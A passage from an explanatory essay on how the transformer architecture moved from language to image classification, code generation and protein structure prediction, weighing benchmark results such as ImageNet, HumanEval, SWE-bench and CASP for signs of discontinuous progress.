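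The best models were also competitive with the leading convolutional systems that were not part of the experiment. Training compute here means the number of days that one core of a TPU, Google's AI chip, would have needed.

| System | Type | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Training cost (core-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Huge | Transformer | 88.55 | 2,500 |
| ViT-Large | Transformer | 87.76 | 680 |
| BiT-L | Convolutional | 87.54 | 9,900 |
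| Noisy Student | Convolutional | 88.4 | 12,300 |

All four used JFT, though Noisy Student used it without the labels. ViT-Huge was slightly more accurate than either convolutional system, with about a quarter of the training computation of BiT-L and a fifth of that of Noisy Student. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pointed out that some of the saving may have come from differences in the training procedure. In a more controlled comparison, ViT needed between a quarter and a half of the computation that convolutional networks needed to reach the same average performance across five datasets.

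Language models owed much of their success to training on unlabelled text, but this approach did not transfer nearly as well to images. When the team hid patches of images and trained ViT-Base to predict their average colour, it reached 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, 2 points better than training from scratch on ImageNet but 4 points behind pre-training with labels. The record therefore depended on hundreds of millions of labelled images that only Google had.

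### DeiT and the need for data

Two months later a team led from Facebook greatly reduced that need. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) trained the ViT-Base architecture only on ImageNet and called the result DeiT. It scored 81.8%, compared with 77.9% for the original, and 83.1% after fine-tuning on higher-resolution images. The main training run took 53 hours on a single machine with eight GPUs.

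The improvement came from the training procedure. It distorted pictures, erased parts of them, blended pairs together and pasted pieces of one into another, so DeiT rarely trained on the same picture twice in the same form. It also skipped layers at random, which makes a deep network easier to train. Touvron and colleagues tested parts of the procedure by removing or replacing them. Accuracy fell to between 75.8% and 81.2% when they changed the picture distortions, and to 74.5% when they used an older method of adjusting the weights. Two variants failed to train, possibly because the other settings no longer suited them.

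So ViT had needed tens of millions of pictures to catch up partly because of how its designers trained it. DeiT still scored slightly below EfficientNet-B7, a convolutional network also trained only on ImageNet, which reached 84.3%.

A second technique, distillation, closed the gap. In distillation, a new model learns to reproduce the answers of a finished model, called the teacher, as well as the correct labels. Touvron and colleagues added an extra token to DeiT for this purpose. With a convolutional teacher that scored 82.9%, DeiT reached 84.5% on higher-resolution pictures and 85.2% with longer training, a point higher than the same architecture had scored after pre-training on JFT.

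A less accurate teacher could produce a more accurate student. A transformer teacher that scored 81.8% produced a student that scored 81.9%, while a convolutional network that scored 80.0% produced one that scored 82.7%. Touvron and colleagues thought the students were probably picking up the convolutional network's inductive bias from its outputs. If so, the best DeiT was a transformer in design but had learned some of the assumptions about images that are built into convolution, so its score doesn't clearly support the view that such assumptions are unnecessary.

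### Was it a jump?

ViT did not clearly improve on the best earlier ImageNet accuracy. A team led by Touvron had reached 88.5% in March 2020 by adjusting the resolution of Noisy Student, and ViT-Huge scored 88.55% seven months later. That 0.05-point gain was about as large as the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs of ViT-Huge.

For the earlier rate, one can start from ResNet-152, a convolutional network published in 2016, which scores 78.3%. The rise from there to 88.5% took about four years, or roughly 2.5 points a year. Putting these figures into the formula for a jump gives

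0.05 ÷ 2.5 − 0.6 ≈ −0.6

The negative result means that ViT scored slightly below the trend. The trend is crude because it rests on two points, and part of the rise came from extra training data. A better estimate would probably still give a negative result, unless progress before ViT had been slower than about a tenth of a point a year. On other tests, ViT's gains over BiT-L were larger but still modest, such as 94.6% against 93.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

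The reduction in training compute looks more like a jump. Slightly higher accuracy with a fifth of the compute is a considerable advance, though the controlled comparison suggests that the architecture accounts for a factor of two to four. The formula can't convert this reduction into years without a comparable record of how fast training compute had been falling.

Progress would have looked much more dramatic to anyone following only transformers. The largest Image GPT scored 72.0% in the same year that ViT scored 88.55%. The figures are not strictly comparable, since OpenAI trained Image GPT without labels and froze it before the test. Even so, image transformers went from an impractical curiosity to the top of the ranking within months, while the top score barely moved.

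### What the researchers expected

Alexey Dosovitskiy, who led the work on ViT, had been trying to scale up convolutional networks when he saw transformers take over language processing. "We started wondering if we could do something similar in vision," he told Quanta Magazine in 2022. According to the magazine's article *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?*, ViT classified images with over 90% accuracy, far better than he had expected, and rose to the top of the ImageNet ranking.

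The paper's results only partly support that figure. ViT's accuracy was 88.55% on the standard ImageNet test and 90.72% on ImageNet-ReaL, which uses the same pictures with corrected labels. But BiT-L and Noisy Student had also passed 90% on ImageNet-ReaL, with 90.54% and 90.55%, so the figure is a poor measure of how far ViT exceeded expectations. Dosovitskiy's surprise may still be genuine, though the account of it is a journalist's paraphrase from more than a year later. The team wrote in the paper that the strategy "works surprisingly well" with pre-training on large datasets. They also found it somewhat surprising that adding a convolutional network in front of the transformer helped small models but not large ones.

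Five of BiT's seven authors also co-wrote ViT, and the man who had led the last improvement to the convolutional record went on to lead DeiT. Jakob Uszkoreit was the only one of the transformer's inventors on the ViT team. The people best placed to know how good convolutional networks were had decided to try transformers, which suggests that they gave them at least some chance. No one on either team seems to have published a forecast of the score.

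Expectations changed quickly once the results were out. In December 2020 Touvron and colleagues predicted that image transformers would "rapidly become a method of choice". Neil Houlsby, who had worked on both BiT and ViT, told Quanta Magazine that transformers or their derivatives, including models that add attention to existing designs, would quite likely replace convolutional networks in the medium term. Atlas Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, thought future models were more likely to use both. The ImageNet ranking at the start of 2022 was consistent with all three views. A hybrid was first and an updated ViT second, while purely convolutional networks, which later caught up, barely made the top ten.

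## From natural language to computer code

A program is already a string of characters, so a language model can read and write it without a new kind of token like the one ViT's designers invented for pictures. OpenAI's Codex, the best-known early transformer for code, kept GPT-3's layers and changed only its vocabulary. GPT-3's vocabulary suited English prose but used too many tokens for the long runs of spaces that indent a program. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that adding tokens for runs of different lengths reduced the number of tokens needed to represent code by about 30%.

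This move is harder to classify because it was easy. Web pages contain a lot of code, so a model that learns English from the web also learns some programming. Its ability to write programs could therefore be a side effect of broad training data rather than an architecture transfer.

### The naturalness of software

Researchers were applying language models to code well before the transformer. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, argued that programming languages allow great complexity but that the programs people actually write are mostly simple and repetitive. They tested this with n-gram models, which count how often each token has followed the few tokens before it and use the counts to predict the next one. Their measure was cross-entropy, the average surprise per token in bits:

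*H* = −(1 ÷ *n*) × Σ log<sub>2</sub> *p*(token | the tokens before it)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and one that always gives it one eighth scores 3 bits. On English books and articles, the n-gram models scored about 10 bits with no context and just under 8 with the longest context. On Java programs, they typically scored between 3 and 4 bits, and sometimes under 2.

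Java's grammar is much stricter than English's, so Hindle and colleagues checked whether their models had learnt much beyond syntax. They trained a model on each of ten Java projects and tested it on the other nine. Each model always predicted the other projects less well than unseen parts of its own. Since all ten projects share Java's syntax, the models had also learnt patterns specific to their own project.

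This check does not measure how much of the gap between Java and English comes from syntax, but *Is Code Really More 'Natural' Than English?* (2019) reported that most of it does. With semicolons, braces and similar tokens removed, code was only slightly more repetitive than technical English, although calls to ready-made functions remained highly predictable. This weakens the claim that code is much easier to predict than English, but a transfer from English to code only requires the two to be about equally predictable.

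Hindle and colleagues also built a tool that added suggestions from an n-gram model to Eclipse, a popular program for writing Java. Eclipse already suggested the next token by working out what the rules of the language allowed. In a test on 200 files, the combination made 33–67% more correct suggestions than Eclipse alone for tokens of up to six characters, and 3–16% more for longer ones.

They proposed treating the move from an English description to code as a translation problem, using comments and change logs paired with code. They wanted to find existing code rather than write new code, but the idea was close to what Codex later did. They also expected better models to use information about syntax and variable types, but the transformers that later dominated the field mostly did without it.

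### Completion with GPT-2

In 2019 developers were using both approaches. Microsoft's code completion system for its Visual Studio Code editor used program structure. Svyatkovskiy, Zhao and colleagues (2019) explain in *Pythia* that they trained its deep-learning models on contexts taken from syntax trees, which represent a program's grammatical structure. Deep TabNine, released that July, treated code as text. Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported that it was based on GPT-2 and trained on about two million files from GitHub, the main public code-sharing site. It could infer a function's name and inputs from documentation in ordinary English.

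Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, commented on it in a tweet on 18 July 2019, which Packt Hub reproduced. He had tried related ideas years before with small recurrent networks that read one character at a time, and had not found them very useful. He wrote that with GPT-2 and more focus, "this may start to work quite well". The forecast is vague, but it came two years before Codex.

Deep TabNine appeared about two years after the transformer paper. Its release is hard to count as the end of the transfer lag, because there was no common test for comparing it with its rivals. When Chen and colleagues tested Tabnine's largest free model in 2021, it solved 2.6% of their problems on the first attempt.

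### GPT-3's unplanned programs

OpenAI built GPT-3 to predict the next token of text, mostly from the web and books. Within weeks of its release in 2020, people outside the company were using it to write programs. Jordan Singer, a product designer at the payments company Square, gave it a few English descriptions of phone apps, each with matching code for the design tool Figma. GPT-3 then wrote code for new descriptions, sometimes with flaws that he could fix with a tweak or two. *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (New York Times, 24 November 2020) called the behaviour entirely new and said "it surprised even the designers of GPT-3".

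That sentence is the reporter's own. The article also quotes two senior OpenAI researchers, though neither was speaking specifically about code. Dario Amodei said that GPT-3 had an "emergent quality" because it could recognise a pattern in a few examples and continue it. Ilya Sutskever said it had "a capability that no one thought possible", meaning that a layperson could get useful behaviour out of it with five minutes of examples. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been more cautious that summer. *Did a Person Write This Headline?* (Simonite, 2020) quotes a tweet in which he called the excitement about GPT-3 "way too much" and pointed to its serious weaknesses.

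In July 2021, Chen and colleagues reported first-hand that early tests had shown GPT-3 could write simple Python programs from short English descriptions. They called the ability rudimentary, but exciting because nobody had explicitly trained the model for it. Two months later, The New York Times' *A.I. Can Now Write Its Own Computer Code. That's Good News for Humans* repeated that the researchers had been surprised, and said GPT-3 had apparently learnt from the many programs posted online.

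Chen and colleagues also report that they collected the training data for Codex in May 2020, the month OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, so any surprise cannot have lasted long. Some of OpenAI's staff evidently thought it was worth preparing for large-scale training on code before most outsiders had seen GPT-3 write any.

GPT-3 wrote code for apps with the same weights it used to write poems, and its training data had included code. OpenAI did not train a new model or change the old one, so this was not an architecture transfer. OpenAI had not planned for people to use GPT-3 for programming.

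### The Codex experiment

Chen and colleagues built Codex to test how much better the same design would do with far more code. They collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub projects and removed those that looked machine-generated, which left 159 gigabytes. They then trained models with between 12 million and 12 billion parameters on this data, for 100 billion tokens.

The Codex team wrote 164 programming problems by hand for a new test, HumanEval, because GitHub already contained solutions to most published problems. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and the model has to write the rest. The largest Codex model solved one problem, summing the odd numbers in even positions of a list, in about 17% of its attempts.

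Translation scores such as BLEU work badly on programs, because two correct solutions can look very different and one wrong character can break a program that otherwise matches the reference. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores than right ones, so they ran every program on unit tests, small checks that a given input produces the required output. Each problem had 7.7 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

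A programmer rarely gets everything right first time, so the team also measured the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. They generated *n* programs for each problem, counted the *c* correct ones and calculated

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the probability that *k* programs picked at random from the *n* are all wrong. Suppose that a model writes 10 programs, 2 of them are correct, and the user can try 3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three programs and C(8, 3) = 56 ways to pick three wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 56 ÷ 120, or about 0.53. The score for the whole test is the average over all problems.

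A simpler method would take the observed success rate of 0.2 and calculate 1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.49. Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is too low on average. They reduced the remaining noise by generating 200 programs per problem.

These are the results in percent:

| Model | Parameters | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4 | 11.3 | 21.4 |
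| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6 | 15.7 | 27.7 |
| Codex | 12 million | 2.0 | 3.6 | 8.6 |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2 | 20.4 | 36.3 |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8 | 46.8 | 72.3 |

The version of GPT-3 on the team's chart scored 0%. It had 12 billion parameters, while the version the public had been using had 175 billion. It was also tested with a single attempt at each problem and no worked examples, whereas Singer had given GPT-3 several examples. These differences could explain why the score seems to contradict the stories of 2020.

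The scores for 100 attempts assume that someone can tell which program is right. Codex-S, a version trained further on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100. When the team kept only the program to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token, the score was 44.5%. Repeated sampling therefore helps most when there are tests to run, as there often are in programming but not in translation or essay writing.

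Codex was much weaker on longer instructions. Chen and colleagues built problems by chaining simple steps, such as converting text to lower case and then removing every third character. Each added step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. They also expected a strong student who had finished an introductory computer science course to solve more of HumanEval than Codex could, even though the student would have seen only a tiny fraction of the code Codex was trained on.

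HumanEval had no earlier scores, so it can't show whether Codex was a jump in capability. Results on an older test, APPS, are mixed. Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory problems on the first attempt, compared with 3.9% for GPT-Neo. With five attempts, Codex solved 9.7% and GPT-Neo 5.5%. GPT-Neo had also trained on 5,000 APPS problems, while Codex was given a single example in its prompt. Within the Codex family, the success rate rose smoothly with model size, without the kind of threshold that started the dispute about emergent abilities.

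### Data or design

GPT-J comes close to a natural experiment on the role of training data. It is a transformer much like GPT-3, half the size of the version that scored zero, and 8% of its training text was code from GitHub. It solved more than a tenth of the HumanEval problems. The two models differ in other ways too, but the extra code is the obvious explanation. A Codex model with 300 million parameters, a twentieth of GPT-J's size, did slightly better.

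Chen and colleagues started training Codex from GPT-3's weights because they expected its English to help with problems written in English. To their surprise, the final results were no better than when they started from random weights, though training went faster. They suggested that the code dataset might be so large that starting from GPT-3 no longer improved the final results.

Codex counts as an architecture transfer by the definition used for images and proteins, because the design could learn programming from code files alone, without weights from general English text. The files contained English comments and descriptions, so the separation from natural language was incomplete. The move from English to code was also the smallest of the well-known transfers, because both are sequences of tokens in which each token depends on the ones before it.

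According to *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024), the developers of Code Llama, a family of code models Meta released in 2023, found that a general language model with additional training on code beat the same architecture trained only on code. They held the training budget fixed. Starting from a trained language model should help more when training stops early, so this later result is compatible with the earlier, seemingly different finding on starting weights.

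### AlphaCode

DeepMind's AlphaCode, announced in February 2022, tackled programming contests, where competitors must devise an algorithm and not just turn instructions into code. Li, Choi and colleagues trained its transformers on 715 gigabytes of code from GitHub and then on past contest problems (*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, 2022). For each new problem, the system wrote a large number of programs and discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement. It then grouped similar programs and submitted at most ten.

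In simulations of ten recent contests on the website Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 participants, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle. Li and colleagues estimated that its rating would be in the top 28% of users who had competed in the previous six months. They thought AlphaCode did better on this second measure because stronger competitors enter more often. *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022) pointed out that all the available results came from DeepMind itself.

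A version of AlphaCode without the team's modifications performed about as well as Codex. These modifications included a transformer that could generate programs with less compute, which made mass sampling practical, so design contributed something. The team gave equal prominence to better data and to sampling with filtering.

They also found that in earlier collections of contest problems, at least 30% of the programs that passed every test were wrong, because there were too few tests to catch the errors. They reduced this to 4% by adding tests. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) warns more generally that pass@*k* is only as good as the unit tests behind it.

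### SWE-bench, from 2% to a flawed ceiling

HumanEval problems take a few lines to solve, while professional programmers mostly change large existing programs. SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton published in 2023, tests whether models can make such changes, using real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code, and has to produce a change that fixes the problem. The change must pass two sets of tests that the model doesn't see. One set failed before the original human fix, and the other checks whether everything else still works.

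In 2023 the best model solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that software engineers had checked for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. By February 2026 the record on this version was 80.9%. Because the two percentages come from different sets of problems, comparing them overstates the progress somewhat, but the selection probably accounts for little of the gap.

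Scores then rose more slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the test had reached a limit and published its findings on 23 February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required a detail that the problem description never mentioned, such as a function named `get_annotation`. Others checked for additional fixes that the description left out.

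That comes to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%, and the record was already close to that. Any higher score would require guessing unstated requirements or having seen the answers.

OpenAI found evidence that models had been trained on some of the test's problems, which come from public projects whose code developers use for training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of certain problems or their original fixes from memory. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem's description and the exact fix when given only its identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later audited that test and noted that leading models' scores on its public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

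These flaws affect the size of the recent gains more than the overall upward trend. Memorised answers can raise a score and unfair tests can lower it, so 80.9% may overstate or understate the models' ability. But neither problem could plausibly explain a rise from 2% to about 80%.

### Gains without a new architecture

As far as developers have disclosed, nearly all the leading systems in this record were transformers, including the one that solved 2% of SWE-bench. The architecture may have been necessary for the later scores, but it can't explain why they rose. HumanEval scores give a rough idea of the effect of other changes. The table combines Chen and colleagues' results with scores from *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) and *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models*.

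| What changed | Comparison | HumanEval score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Codex, from 12 million to 12 billion parameters | 2.0 → 28.8 |
| More code in training | LLaMA (65 billion parameters) and Code Llama (7 billion) | 23.7 → 33.5 |
| Further training on correct functions | Codex and Codex-S | 28.8 → 37.7 |
| Further training to follow instructions | DeepSeek-Coder (33 billion), before and after | 50.3 → 69.2 |
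| 100 attempts, with tests to pick the right one | Codex (12 billion) | 28.8 → 72.3 |

The gains can't be added together, because they come from different models and the changes overlap. The newer model in the second row is also only about a ninth the size of the older one, so the figures probably understate the benefit of code. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, also credited data. In August 2021 he attributed Codex's skill to billions of lines of public code, according to Steven Levy's Wired column *OpenAI Is Making Coding As Easy As Talking to a Smart Speaker*.

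Two later changes are harder to measure. From late 2024, developers made much heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. Code suits this method because unit tests can supply the reward automatically. Developers also gave models tools to search a project, edit files and run programs, whereas the first systems on SWE-bench had to write a fix in one go. *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI's page tracking scores, notes that Epoch significantly upgraded the software providing these tools in February 2026. Part of any rise in scores from before to after the upgrade could therefore come from the tools rather than the model.

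Chen and colleagues did not report training a recurrent network on the same 159 gigabytes of Python with the same computing power, so their results don't isolate the transformer's own contribution. Karpathy's disappointing early trials suggest that a recurrent network would have done worse, but they were on a far smaller scale than Codex.

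## From language and images to protein structure

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in its chain, so a transformer can process it as easily as a sentence or a program. The hard part is predicting the three-dimensional shape the chain folds into. Biologists want to know where each atom ends up because the shape strongly affects what the protein does. Determining a single protein's structure in a laboratory can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, put the number of unique proteins with known structures at around 100,000, compared with billions of known sequences.

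DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered two different systems in the field's main contest. AlphaFold (2018) used a convolutional network of a kind developed for images, and AlphaFold 2 (2020) used attention. Both architectures were transferred from other fields, but the second transfer involved far more redesign than the transformer's moves to images or code.

### Clues from related sequences

Related proteins in different species usually fold into much the same shape even when their sequences have diverged. Researchers line up these sequences in a table called an alignment, with one protein per row and one position in the chain per column.

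*CASP14* (2020), a blog post by a doctoral student at Oxford, explains why such a table contains information about shape. Suppose a negatively charged amino acid touches a positively charged one, and their attraction helps hold the protein together. If a mutation makes the first positive, the protein may no longer fold unless the second becomes negative. Over millions of years, the columns for these two positions tend to change together, even if the amino acids are far apart in the chain. Columns that change together are therefore a sign of contact.

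Amino acids that change together don't always touch. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may also change together. For years, only about 20% of researchers' most confident contact predictions were correct. Statistical methods that could separate direct from indirect links by considering all pairs at once raised this to 47% in 2016. Deep neural networks raised it to 70% in 2018, according to the organisers' overview of that year's contest, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019).

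### How CASP keeps score

By the early 1990s, several groups had claimed rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but some had probably tested their methods on proteins whose structures they already knew. Scientists led by John Moult set up CASP in 1994 to prevent this. Every two years, the organisers send predictors only the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved, or are about to solve, and have not made public. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing who made each prediction.

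The main score is GDT_TS. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and check how far each amino acid's central carbon atom is from its proper place. If *P*<sub>d</sub> is the percentage of these atoms within *d* ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), then

GDT_TS = (*P*<sub>1</sub> + *P*<sub>2</sub> + *P*<sub>4</sub> + *P*<sub>8</sub>) ÷ 4

A model with 45% of its atoms within 1 ångström, 65% within 2, 80% within 4 and 90% within 8 would score 70. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), by Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were assessors in 2020, gives a rough guide to the scale. A random model scores about 20, a model with the right overall fold about 50, and one that is accurate both overall and locally about 70. Above 80, more of the details are correct, and above 95 a model is as good as one built from experimental data.

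The easiest targets have a close relative of known structure that a team can copy and adjust. The hardest, which CASP calls free-modelling targets, have no detectable relative of known structure. Lupas and colleagues describe the first free-modelling predictions, in 1994, as essentially random. After some early progress, results largely stalled from 2002 until 2016, and some in the field wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem.

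### AlphaFold and the contact map as an image

A contact map is a square grid with one row and one column for each amino acid, and a mark wherever two of them touch. It looks like a black-and-white picture, and researchers began treating it as one. Jinbo Xu's group trained a deep residual network, a design that had recently done well at image recognition, to turn the correlations from an alignment into a cleaner contact map. The group published this work before DeepMind entered CASP, so academics made the first transfer from images to protein structure.

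Shortly before the 2018 results came out, Xu switched from predicting contacts to predicting distances. DeepMind, which had apparently come up with the same idea independently, took it further. For every pair of amino acids, AlphaFold's network estimated the probability of each range of distances. The team turned these probabilities into an energy function, in which unlikely distances had higher energy, and then adjusted the chain step by step to lower the total. *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019) reports that DeepMind had started with more complicated folding methods and found only halfway through the contest that this simple one was enough. The network was hundreds of layers deep. It used dilated convolutions, whose filters skip positions to cover a wider area, so it could relate distant parts of the chain.

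The review *Before and after AlphaFold2* reports that AlphaFold came first on the free-modelling targets, with 52.8 against the runner-up's 36.6 on a score that adds up how far a group's predictions are above the average. But AlphaFold produced the best model for only about a third of all targets, and the field as a whole had also improved.

Residual networks date from 2015, so they took about three years to reach protein structure prediction. Attention took about as long. Google published "Attention Is All You Need" in June 2017, and DeepMind used attention in the CASP round of May to July 2020. AlphaFold 2 was competing before the Vision Transformer appeared in October 2020.

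### Inside AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 takes in the protein's sequence, an alignment of related sequences and, where available, the structures of a few relatives. It keeps its working information in two tables, both filled with vectors:

- The alignment representation has a vector for every amino acid in every related sequence.
- The pair representation has a vector for every pair of positions in the target protein, which comes to contain information about how they are placed relative to each other.

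A stack of 48 blocks, which DeepMind named the Evoformer, updates both tables repeatedly. Earlier systems reduced the alignment to summary statistics before passing it to the network. AlphaFold 2 keeps the individual sequences, so training can determine which patterns matter.

Full attention over an alignment would take a lot of computation. An alignment of 100 sequences of 256 amino acids has 25,600 tokens, which means about 655 million comparisons. AlphaFold 2 instead uses axial attention, a method from computer vision that works along one row or one column at a time. Along a row, each position uses information from the other positions in the same sequence. Down a column, it uses information from the same position in the other sequences. This takes about 9 million comparisons in the same example.

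Every block uses each table to update the other. To update the pair representation for positions *i* and *j*, the network multiplies the numbers in one position's vector by those in the other's within each sequence, then adds up the products across sequences. This is similar to measuring whether the two columns change together, but training determines what to measure. The network also uses the pair representation to add a number to each attention score along the rows, so positions that seem spatially related can exchange more information.

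The pair representation also has to describe a shape that can exist. If *i* is 5 ångströms from *j*, and *j* is 6 from *k*, then *i* cannot be more than 11 from *k*. Jumper and colleagues did not impose this rule directly but arranged the calculation so that the three sides of each triangle inform one another. One kind of update changes the vector *z* for the pair *ij* using the other two sides, for every possible third position *k*. Leaving out some rescaling, it is

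*z*<sub>ij</sub> ← *z*<sub>ij</sub> + Σ<sub>k</sub> *a*<sub>ik</sub> × *b*<sub>jk</sub>

where *a* and *b* are vectors calculated from the pair representation. This is multiplication and addition, with no attention involved. A second kind does use attention. The pair *ij* draws on other pairs that share one of its positions, such as *ik*, with weights that also depend on the remaining side, *jk*.

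The structure module then builds the protein's shape. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid body that can move and turn freely, and starts with all of them at the same point. At first it ignores the links that join them in a chain, so it can improve every part of the structure at once. Its version of attention gives each amino acid a few points in space as well as the usual queries and keys, and attention is stronger between amino acids whose points lie close together. This is called invariant point attention because turning or moving the whole protein doesn't change the result.

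Finally, the system feeds its output back in and runs the whole network again, up to three more times. DeepMind calls this recycling. To track the network's progress, Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to predict the protein's shape after each block. The prediction for a bacterial transport protein was nearly right within the first few layers. For a coronavirus protein with few known relatives, the network kept rearranging the parts until almost the end.

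### Which parts mattered

DeepMind published ablations along with the system. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who develops structure prediction methods and was one of the paper's reviewers, discussed them in a blog post, *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021). The table combines his interpretation with results from Jumper and colleagues.

| Change to AlphaFold 2 | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove invariant point attention | Almost none |
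| Remove recycling as well | Considerable drop |
| Keep only one of the two kinds of triangle update | Still high, but lower than with both |
| Stop training it to fill in hidden parts of the alignment | Large drop for proteins with few known relatives |
| Train only on experimental structures | Considerable drop |
| Remove both databases of sequences from environmental samples | 6.1 points lower on GDT_TS |
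| Remove just one of these databases | 0.4 or 0.7 points lower |
| Stop averaging over several runs of the main network | Little or none |

The first row shocked AlQuraishi. He and many other researchers had been working on networks that respect rotations in space, and invariant point attention was the most admired part of the design before publication. Without it, the network can still get the coordinates from the alignment representation's row for the target protein. He concluded that recycling and invariant point attention do much the same job, since accuracy fell considerably only when both were missing. He also read the results as showing that removing recycling alone made almost no difference, but Jumper and colleagues write that recycling "contributes markedly to accuracy", so its separate importance is in doubt.

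The database rows show that the results depended on data as well as design. Accuracy barely changed for most targets when DeepMind removed the sequences, but it fell by more than 20 points for a few, probably because the remaining databases contained too few of their relatives. Training only on experimental structures also lowered accuracy. For the full system, DeepMind had trained a first version on known structures, used it to predict about 350,000 others, and then trained a new network on a mixture of the two. This method resembles the one behind the image classifier Noisy Student.

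None of these experiments tests how a convolutional version of AlphaFold 2 would have done with the same alignments, training and structure module. In the organisers' overview of the 2020 round, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) list four main changes since 2018: replacing convolution with attention, producing coordinates directly, building in some facts about protein geometry, and estimating the confidence of each part of the prediction. They considered convolution poorly suited to the task and were surprised that it had worked so well.

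### How much of it is a transformer?

AlphaFold 2 draws heavily on language models. Its Evoformer relies largely on attention, and one of its training tasks, predicting hidden amino acids, comes from BERT. But the pair representation, the triangle updates and most of the structure module are not in the 2017 transformer. DeepMind redesigned the transformer's layers for proteins, whereas earlier work on code and images had left them unchanged.

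The redesign also took the opposite approach to the Vision Transformer, which relied on more data instead of built-in assumptions. DeepMind, which had about 170,000 experimental structures and no quick way to get more, built assumptions about geometry into the network. Jumper and colleagues credit these with helping it learn far more efficiently from limited data.

AlphaFold 2 is better described as a new architecture with attention as its main borrowed part than as "a transformer reused for proteins." Some training methods also transferred. Gould and Vrba's concept of exaptation fits it rather poorly, because people deliberately rebuilt attention for its new use.

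### How large were the jumps?

CASP has a longer record than most machine learning benchmarks, so it is a better test of the jump formula. The figures below are approximate scores for the best models on the hardest targets, read from the organisers' trend lines. The 1994 figure is based on the assumption that "essentially random" meant a score of about 20.

| Year | Score on the hardest targets |
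|---|---|
| 1994 | 20 |
| 2016 | 40 |
| 2018 | 60 |
| 2020 | 85 |

From 1994 to 2016, scores rose by about 0.9 points a year. At that rate, the 20-point gain of 2018 represents 22 years of progress in two, a jump of 20 years. If one includes 2018 in the trend, the rate becomes 1.7 points a year and the gain of 2020 comes out as

25 ÷ 1.7 − 2 ≈ 13 years

Both exceed the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a "substantial" discontinuity. But the long trend is mostly stagnation, which inflates both results. Taking only the rate from 2016 to 2018, which was 10 points a year, gives

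25 ÷ 10 − 2 = 0.5 years

On that basis, AlphaFold 2 was barely ahead of schedule. AlQuraishi compared progress in 2018 with the average between 2012 and 2016 and estimated that the field had made about 1.8 rounds' worth of progress in one two-year round. That would put the first AlphaFold about 1.6 years ahead of schedule, rather than 20.

The score also has a ceiling, and the distance from it fell from 60 points in 2016 to 40 in 2018 and 15 in 2020. Using the logarithm of that distance, as AI Impacts did for AlexNet's error rate, gives a jump of about 3 years for AlphaFold 2. Estimates of the jump from half a year to 13 years are therefore defensible, depending on the scale and on when the trend starts. The clearest break from the earlier trend came between 2014 and 2018, when a long stagnation ended, and AlphaFold 2 then continued at a pace that was already unusually fast.

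AlphaFold 2 looks more exceptional when compared with other teams' work in 2020. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best group. Another group had a higher GDT_TS on only four targets. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* that DeepMind led by 244.0 to 90.8 on the summed ranking score. But the other groups had also improved. Their best results were well above the first AlphaFold's, and by 2020 even automatic servers had reached the best results of 2018.

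It is hard to say how many years behind academics were. After reading the method paper, AlQuraishi guessed that they would have needed at least another five or six years to arrive at AlphaFold 2. David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported similar accuracy within months, but by then it knew the problem could be solved and had heard an outline of the method.

### A forecast with a date

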